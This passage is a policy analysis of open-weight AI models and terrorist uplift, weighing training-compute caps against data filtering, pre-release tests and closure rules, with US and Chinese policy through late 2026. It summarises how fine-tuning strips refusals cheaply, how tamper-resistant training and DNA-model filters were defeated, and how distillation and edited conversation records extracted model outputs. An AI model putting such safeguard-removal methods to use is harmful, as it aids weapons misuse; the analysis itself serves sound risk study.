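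An attacker could also pay someone else to run the model, and hosted open models are cheap. AISI estimated that one long cyberattack test cost about $85 with a leading closed model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A host in a country with loose rules could offer a version altered to never refuse requests, and its customers would need no more skill than users of any other chatbot.

The hardware barrier also falls over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. So a group that cannot run a very large open model today can expect to run a similarly capable one on a home computer within about a year.

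### Who gains from publication?

A government that restricted open models would give up some of their large benefits. Organisations can run these models without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on a version that no company can change or withdraw. AISI adds that some safety research requires access to the weights. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with little commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on their phones without a signal.

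Countries without leading AI developers have the most to lose. According to a count Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that advanced AI needs. The United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's performance in large AI clusters, and China has about 15%. Most other countries choose between an open model and a foreign company's service, which a foreign government may cut off, as the United States temporarily did with Fable 5.

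Many of these benefits don't depend on publishing the most capable models. A model that diagnoses cassava disease or transcribes te reo Māori doesn't help a terrorist build a weapon, so a government worried about dangerous biological capability could leave such models alone. Benefit and risk are harder to separate in general models, because a ministry that wants its own copy of a leading model for medical research wants much the same abilities that a weapons maker would.

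Open models could also help defenders more than attackers. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. Sophisticated attackers may steal the model, copy its abilities or use a foreign equivalent while ordinary defenders wait, in which case withholding it gives the attackers a head start.

Commey's model makes this precise. Suppose that a group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate *λ* per year. Its chance of still lacking one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). If having the model is worth *q* to the group, immediate publication adds *q* × *e*^(−*λt*) to the capability it could expect at that time. Commey's baseline rates give these results after one year:

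| Group | *λ* | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Share of *q* that publication adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 39% |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Near 0 | Near 0% | Nearly 100% |

Publishing a model's weights helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers, but it most helps opportunistic attackers, who would otherwise have no comparable model. Most terrorist groups and lone attackers are much closer to opportunistic than sophisticated, since they cannot steal a guarded model or build their own. The argument that restrictions delay defenders is therefore stronger against restrictions aimed at states than against those aimed at terrorists.

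The rates are assumptions, and Commey does not claim that the model settles which policy is best. Publication, publication with safeguards, restricted access and a period of early access for defenders are each best under some assumed values. Commey also points out that removable safeguards are still somewhat useful, because they deter misuse by people who don't bother to remove them.

Defence against biological weapons also depends less on open models than defence against cyberattacks does. Thousands of independent programmers can use an open model to repair their own software. Vaccines and disease surveillance depend on far fewer organisations, mainly laboratories and health agencies, which a company can vet and give access to a closed model. This helps less where the company or its government excludes foreigners.

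### Does restriction miss the main weakness?

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes argues that keeping weights closed does not address the real weakness, which is that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a paid service. Gomes cites research in which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used such a service to remove a closed OpenAI model's safeguards for less than $0.20.

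This weakness has different consequences in closed and published models. A company that fine-tunes a closed model for a customer still runs the altered version, so it can inspect the customer's training data, filter the answers, close the account or stop offering the service. No one can do any of this to a private copy. Companies can reduce the fault that Qi and colleagues found, but publishing a model's weights makes it permanent.

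Gomes also expects restriction to push people towards unmonitored models and foreign providers, so that governments see less of how models are used. This is plausible for ordinary users, who will take whichever tool they can get. For terrorists it matters only if the unmonitored models are good enough to help. An attacker forced to use a much weaker model is less dangerous, even if nobody can see what he asks it. But alternatives that lag by a few months are not much weaker, and Gomes's point becomes stronger as open models improve.

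Gomes would prefer to govern the hardware, using chips that can prove what software they are running and limit unapproved work. This could restore some control over private copies, but it would not affect chips already in use, and governments would have to agree on which uses to approve.

### Added risk over models already public

Developers of open models usually defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, meaning that it adds little danger beyond what people can already do. If terrorists can download several capable models today, one more that is no better gives them almost nothing. OpenAI reasoned this way about gpt-oss, and Reflection did about Beam. Reflection rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models.

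Reflection also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a dangerous historical virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and 17 of the 20 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices with biological weapons, though it also says the trial was too small for a statistically significant result and did not test laboratory work.

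The low scores support the view that most people still could not make a weapon with an open model. But an attack needs only one person or group to succeed, so the exceptional user is more worrying than the averages suggest. The participants also used a pre-launch version of Beam, and a terrorist could use a version without refusals.

Comparing each release with the last is the right way to decide whether that release matters, since blocking it would prevent only the harm it adds. The method can still allow a large total increase in risk. If ten releases each raise the yearly chance of an attack by 5%, none looks important, but together they raise it by 63%. Developers also choose what to compare against, and Zhang notes that an agreed baseline is often hard to establish. A company that compares its model with the best existing open model will find less added risk than one that compares it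 with the open models of a year ago.

According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), it is unclear how much risk open models will add compared with closed ones, and a good outcome will probably involve both. The paper also notes that private companies currently have little incentive to develop safeguards that would still work after a model's weights are published.

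Even perfect safeguards on closed models deny an attacker only the help that open models cannot already give. As open models catch up with closed ones, those safeguards protect less, and more of the remaining risk depends on which weights developers choose to publish.

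## Does open release call for a compute cap or for other limits before release?

Open release gives states a much stronger reason to act before a model reaches users, but capping training compute is usually not the best way to do so. In the running example, a rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models removes more of the terrorist risk than a cap does, while letting states continue training. A cap does better if states cannot enforce such a rule, or if thieves and imitators spread dangerous capabilities anyway. By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had adopted a general ban on publishing dangerous models.

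### What open release adds to the value of a cap

In the earlier example, access controls removed 80% of a risk worth $10 billion a year, and adding a cap was worth $1 billion. If open release means that access controls remove only 20%, $8 billion of the risk remains and the cap is worth $4 billion, four times as much. The damage needed for a cap costing $60 billion a year to break even then falls from $60 trillion to $15 trillion, which is well below the estimates for COVID-19.

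Open release also raises the value of other limits. If states kept dangerous weights closed, access controls would again remove 80% of the risk. The remaining risk would fall from $8 billion to $2 billion, making closure worth $6 billion a year. Adding a cap would then be worth only $1 billion again.

These figures assume full compliance. If closure achieves only a share *k* of its full effect, it is worth $6 billion × *k*, which is less than the cap's $4 billion when *k* is below two-thirds. But states may also break a cap. If the cap achieves a share *m* of its full effect, it protects better than closure only when *m* is more than 1.5 times *k*, and the extra protection must still justify a much higher cost.

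### Four limits compared

| Limit | What it stops | Main cost | How others could check it | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving hazardous data out of training | Models learning dangerous knowledge directly | Weaker help for legitimate research on pathogens | Test the finished model | Each developer can act alone |
| Tests before release | Publication of models that fail | Delay, and scarce specialist staff | Repeat the tests on the same weights | A government with power to block the release |
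| Closure above a danger threshold | Free copies of the most dangerous models | Loss of open access to some leading models | Look for published weights | Every state with a developer near the threshold |
| Cap on training compute | Training of any model above the limit | Slower AI progress in every field | Track chips and inspect data centres | Every state that can carry out large training runs |

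The first three limits leave states free to train models of any size. States can also combine these limits, for example by testing every model and blocking the open release of only those that fail.

### Filtering the training data of language models

Training a model to refuse leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, where fine-tuning can bring it out. If the developer filters the relevant texts out of the training data, the model may never acquire the knowledge, and an attacker has to find the material and train the model on it. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

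*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, provides some of the best evidence on limiting models before release. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without texts relevant to biological threats. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, and they lost no noticeable ability in other subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation. However, the models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, so an attacker who finds the right documents can partly replace what the filter removed.

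Results also depend on how much the filter catches. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, filtering reduced a model's score on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss. Its staff then trained a version further, including with web browsing, and that version scored close to OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The filter may have lowered the score, but it did not leave a large gap between the two models.

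Filtering is the easiest of the four limits to adopt. A developer needs nobody's permission, and China's 2024 safety framework already advises companies to exclude sensitive weapons data. Developers could also train a second, unfiltered model and offer it only to vetted scientists. Filtering is hard to verify, however, because few companies publish their training data. Outsiders can test the finished model and try to retrain it, but a poor score could mean either that the filter worked or that the testers did not try hard enough.

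### Biological AI models relearn what developers leave out

Filtering has worked less well for biological AI models. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Wei, Siegel and Henderson, in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, describe two ways researchers recovered some of the missing knowledge.

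The first way was fine-tuning. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter version on a small set of related viruses, and it soon predicted the sequences of the excluded kind about as well as harmless ones. This took less than an hour on a single H100 chip. The second way needed no fine-tuning. The researchers applied a simple statistical method to the model's internal activity and found signals that predicted the effects of mutations about as well as ESM2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered its data. Related organisms share much of their biology, which may be why a model can learn about one virus from another.

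The recovered ability was weak. Predictions of how mutations affect a virus correlated at only about 0.2 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect. Wei and colleagues consider that far too low for reliable misuse. They had data on disease severity for only one virus, influenza A. Chan and colleagues report a similar result from another study, in which researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on 110 harmful human viruses. The fine-tuned model gained a modest ability to identify coronavirus variants that evade immunity.

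The filter did not fully remove the knowledge, but what came back would have been of little use to an attacker. What comes back in better models could be more useful. Developers also have fewer alternatives to filtering for models that process DNA or protein sequences than for language models, because sequence models cannot recognize a user's intent or refuse a request.

Many of these tools are already public. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. The surveyors examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open.

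### Tamper-resistant training

A developer can also try to train a model so that later fine-tuning fails to restore a dangerous ability. If this worked reliably, developers could publish weights without giving attackers much help, and the conflict between openness and safety would largely disappear.

Safeguards meant to withstand fine-tuning do not yet work reliably. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their method withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fairly small changes to the attack could defeat this method and a similar one. Research on biological models has followed the same pattern. Chan and colleagues describe a "weight locking" technique that made standard fine-tuning of DNA models less effective. Attackers who understood the technique recovered some of the ability by rewriting the weights in an equivalent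 form.

Bengio and colleagues still list tamper-resistant removal of dangerous knowledge as a research priority in 2026. A government can fund that work, but would be rash to approve a dangerous model's release on the assumption that the protection will last, because attackers can keep trying new methods on a published model for years.

### Tests before release

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses the term "release-gate regulation" for a system in which a government would decide whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. Independent testers would examine the model first. If the results were unsatisfactory, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The testers would have to attack an open model as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss.

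Testing has an advantage over any rule based on training compute because it applies to the finished model. The Chinese company Z.ai said the cyberattack abilities of its GLM-5.3 advanced faster than expected during post-training, the stage that follows the main training run. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), the company offered the model as a service on 14 August 2026 and published the weights two weeks later. Anthropic then found that GLM-5.3 carried out complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. A test during those two weeks could have revealed this jump in ability, which a compute limit could easily have missed.

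The main weakness of testing before release is that a reassuring result proves little. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also notes that even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Regulators who demand proof of safety may therefore block every advanced open model, while those who require only that tests find no danger will sometimes approve a dangerous model that nobody can recall after release.

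Rival states could, in principle, check each other's tests without seeing each other's secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing models inside secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and does not reveal the weights. They doubt that current chips could resist a determined state. Open models make one part of this easier, because anyone can confirm that the published file matches the one the testers examined.

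A test also needs consequences for models that fail it. Zhang finds that government bodies recognise restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear procedure for doing so.

### Keeping the most dangerous models closed

Under a closure rule, companies could train any model and sell access to it, but they could not publish the weights of any model above an agreed level of danger. For terrorist uplift, that level might resemble CB-1, Anthropic's lower threshold for help with known weapons. Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1.

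Such a rule would preserve most of the benefits of AI. The losses would fall on organisations and countries that need a private copy of a leading general model. Governments could reduce these losses by letting vetted institutions hold the weights under strict security, though each extra copy raises the risk of theft. They could also lift the restriction once vaccines or DNA screening had made the capability less dangerous.

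Checking compliance with a closure rule would require little more than an internet connection, and no access to data centres, because a company that publishes weights wants people to find them. Disputes would arise over which models are above the line, so the rule would depend on the same imperfect tests as a release gate.

The serious problem with a closure rule is that people will have already downloaded the model by the time anyone detects a violation, so the rule mostly relies on deterrence. A compute cap gives states a chance to prevent a violation because large training runs are slow. Five thousand H100 chips would need nearly eight months at full speed to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, which could give inspectors time to find the run and stop it.

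### How low would a cap have to be?

People can keep using models they have already downloaded, so a cap reduces terrorist uplift only if it prevents models that would help an attacker more. That may require a very low cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and that the larger of OpenAI's gpt-oss models took about 5 × 10²⁴. By that estimate, the OpenAI model nearly matched o3 on a biology test with about a quarter of GPT-4's training compute. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed both open models, but the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft by Scher and colleagues would have stopped them.

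Biological AI models can be smaller still:

| Model | Purpose | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicts protein structures | 3 × 10²¹ |
| ESM2, 650 million parameters | Analyses proteins | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | Analyses and generates DNA | 1 × 10²³ |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Designs proteins | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Analyses and generates DNA | 2 × 10²⁴ |

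The AlphaFold 2 figure is Epoch AI's estimate, and the ESM3 figure comes from the model's developers. The others are based on a common rule of thumb, which multiplies six by the number of parameters and the number of units of training data. For the larger Evo 2 model, that is 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁴.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop only the largest models in the table, and the draft treaty's exemption for medical technology might allow even those. The draft requires no report for training below 10²² FLOP. ESM2 used less than half that amount, yet it predicted the effects of mutations about as well as the researchers' probe of Evo 2. A cap low enough to cover such models would also apply to ordinary university research.

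A rule about particular training data or dangerous functions would be more precise than a separate compute limit for biology, since most protein models don't help anyone make a weapon. The US executive order of 2023 set a separate reporting threshold for biology, requiring developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold.

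### How long a cap holds

Because of algorithmic progress, a fixed cap gradually stops working. Suppose a dangerous capability needs *C* FLOP today, the cap is *L*, and the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year. The cap keeps the capability out of reach for

*T* = ln(*C* / *L*) / ln(*g*) years.

If the capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP and the cap is 10²⁴, developers have to become 100 times as efficient to reach it under the cap. That takes about 4.2 years if efficiency triples each year, or 2 years if it improves tenfold each year.

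Threefold is close to a widely used estimate. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) analysed language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

| Halving time | Yearly improvement | How long the cap holds |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 7.8 years |
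| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 4.4 years |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 2.8 years |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 2.0 years |

The estimate may be too low for 2026, because the data end in 2023 and AI systems now do part of the research. Scher and colleagues warn that this automation could bring a great deal of progress within months or a few years. A tenfold yearly improvement is therefore worth taking seriously, though it is outside the range Ho and colleagues found.

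The margin is much smaller for a capability that open models already have. Developers would need only a fivefold improvement in training efficiency to fit a model like gpt-oss under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency tripled each year from the model's release in August 2025, they would reach that point in early 2027, or by the spring of 2026 if it rose tenfold each year.

Improvements made after the main training run further shorten the time the cap would hold. Heim and Koessler report a range of gains that includes tenfold. If these improvements gave a tenfold gain at once and the cap did not count them, only a tenfold gap would remain in the first example, and the cap would hold for 2.1 years instead of 4.2.

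A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers need compute to test new methods, and investors would pay for fewer experiments if nobody could build a larger model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that some of the most important past improvements helped most at large scale, and that efficiency had risen much more slowly for small models. If this continues, developers who stay under a cap will progress more slowly than the estimates suggest. If the cap doubled the time each threefold improvement takes, it would hold for 8.4 years.

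Governments could instead lower the limit as methods improve. If methods improved threefold a year, governments would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, and a limit that started at 10²⁴ FLOP would reach 10²² after 4.2 years. Inspectors would then have to look for clusters of 16 H100s or fewer, which fit in a single room. Regulating compute would lose its main practical advantage, which is that large training runs are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better methods, but that would require states to give up more and verify more.

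### Theft and distillation

A rule against releasing model weights fails if someone steals the weights and publishes them. A compute cap avoids this problem for any model it stops developers from training. This advantage is greatest when security is poor and the capability is so dangerous that a single leak would be a disaster. Otherwise, better security is less burdensome than a cap, and it also protects the models that a cap would still allow.

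Distillation spreads a model's capabilities without anyone stealing its weights. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The second model learns from worked examples instead of discovering the methods itself, so it can be smaller and cheaper. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026) notes that many American companies use the technique on their own models. The dispute is about developers using it on a competitor's model.

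The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China said in a November report that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models. The committees attributed much of China's apparent progress to this practice, known as distillation. They favour a tougher policy towards China, and outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own research. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) also reports that distillation could undercut American limits on chip sales.

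Companies can make distillation harder. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic introduced new protections in October 2026. One stops users from altering the record of a conversation, a method people had used to extract the model's reasoning. Filters on weapons questions also help, because a distilled model cannot learn from answers the original never gives. But harmless answers still transfer general skill in science and problem-solving, which someone could later apply to a weapon.

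Distillation supports a compute cap only in some circumstances. A closure rule also covers the imitator's model, so its developer could train it but not publish it if it were dangerous enough. The rule fails only if the imitator's government doesn't enforce it, and that government might not enforce a cap either. The argument for a cap is stronger if distillation comes to need so little compute that a small group can reproduce a dangerous model on a hidden cluster. Neither a cap nor a closure rule could then stop the copying, so states would have to prevent the original model from being created or keep everyone they don't trust from using it.

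A cap would also be better if states could agree on a number, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, but not on which biological abilities are too dangerous to publish. This could happen because a number leaves less room for argument, and each side could apply it without revealing what its testers know about weapons. But a cap would be far more burdensome, so governments would probably accept one only if they also wanted it for other reasons.

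### American policy on open models

The US government has controlled closed models more strictly than open ones. When it restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). A company that had published its weights could not have complied with the restriction.

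In August the White House completed a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Kyle Chan told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

The US government objects to Chinese open models mainly over intellectual property, cyberattacks and dependence on China. In July, Bessent said the administration supported open-source models but could impose sanctions on foreign companies that stole from American ones. Zhou reports that by mid-October the administration had not responded to distillation by putting any Chinese developer on the Entity List, which restricts trade with named organisations. Instead, it limited what government bodies may buy,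 relied on companies' technical defences and supported American open models.

The House Homeland Security Committee finds that the United States lacks an open-weight model that can compete on price and performance, and its first group of recommendations is titled "Build the American Alternative". Such a model could reduce dependence on China, but it would not keep weapons uplift from terrorists, who could download it as easily as a Chinese one.

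### Chinese policy on open models

China has promoted open release more actively. Luong (2026) writes in *Two Loops* that the country has gone "all in" on open-source AI, and counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and control. Webster (2026) reads the speech as evidence of an unresolved tension in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* The government could stop a company from publishing weights, so officials evidently found the risk of the models released so far acceptable.

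That month Chinese authorities talked with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Quartz (2026) describes a proposal from a May meeting of legal scholars. Developers would only have to register routine open-source software, while intermediate tools would need a security review. The most powerful systems would have to stay within China or remain unreleased, which amounts to a closure rule.

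The Chinese government's draft export rules of 16 October are much less strict. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce proposes to add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list, along with several in biomedicine, including some that involve pathogens. The draft exempts technology that is already public. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that one of the ministry's reasons for the AI controls is that tools for generating malicious code could threaten China and humanity if non-state actors obtained them.

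The draft therefore reflects concern about non-state actors, but it hardly restricts open release. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, while future open releases could receive automatic licences. So a company might face a closer review for giving a large model to one foreign customer than for publishing it for everyone. Access through an online service would not count as an export. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

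Webster thinks a demonstration of AI-designed biological or chemical agents could change Chinese officials' views. Even then, Beijing might require data filtering or stronger refusals instead of banning open release. Chinese models tend to follow American ones by some months, so officials may expect American companies to encounter a new danger first, giving China time to respond. That reasoning is weaker for a biological danger that nobody recognises until after the Chinese weights are public.

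DeepSeek has gone further than the government requires. On 3 December 2026 it published a policy that requires one approval to offer a model through the company's service and another to release its weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists chemical and biological risks among the four areas the policy covers. DeepSeek will compare each candidate model with the strongest open model and with leading closed ones, according to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The policy is a voluntary release gate, and the comparison with other open models could lead DeepSeek to approve increasingly dangerous releases as competitors publish their own.

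Companies could also withhold the weights of some models for commercial reasons. In 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service, which Webster thinks was probably a business decision. It published its top weights again with Qwen 3.8, so governments can't count on such decisions lasting.

### Why one releasing state can defeat the rest

If one state lets its companies publish a dangerous model, people everywhere can download it, including in states that keep their own models closed. Suppose five states have developers able to build such a model, and each state has a 90% chance of preventing a dangerous release in a given year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Over two years, it falls to about 35%.

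An agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the leading developers, but others could eventually catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two countries halted their most advanced work without global enforcement, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. A closure rule would face the same problem, perhaps sooner, because the two countries' closed models would keep improving and give others more to steal or distil.

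Each state also has a reason to leave it to others to keep their models closed. A country that releases a model openly gains users, influence and business for its companies, while the whole world shares the added risk of an attack. If a rival's equally capable model is already public, a state that keeps its own closed gives up those gains and protects almost nobody. A state might therefore agree to keep its models closed only if the others did too.

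States that control the supply of chips have some power over a country that refuses such limits. Belfield proposes that only countries with internationally certified AI regulation be allowed to import advanced chips, whose supply chain is more concentrated than that for nuclear materials. This could enforce a release rule as well as a cap. It would work less well against China, which makes its own chips, though China still wants better ones and might value an offer to relax existing controls.

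US chip controls already affect how often new open models appear. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A longer wait would keep safeguards on closed models useful for longer. The United States can impose that delay on the leading publisher of open weights without limiting its own training.
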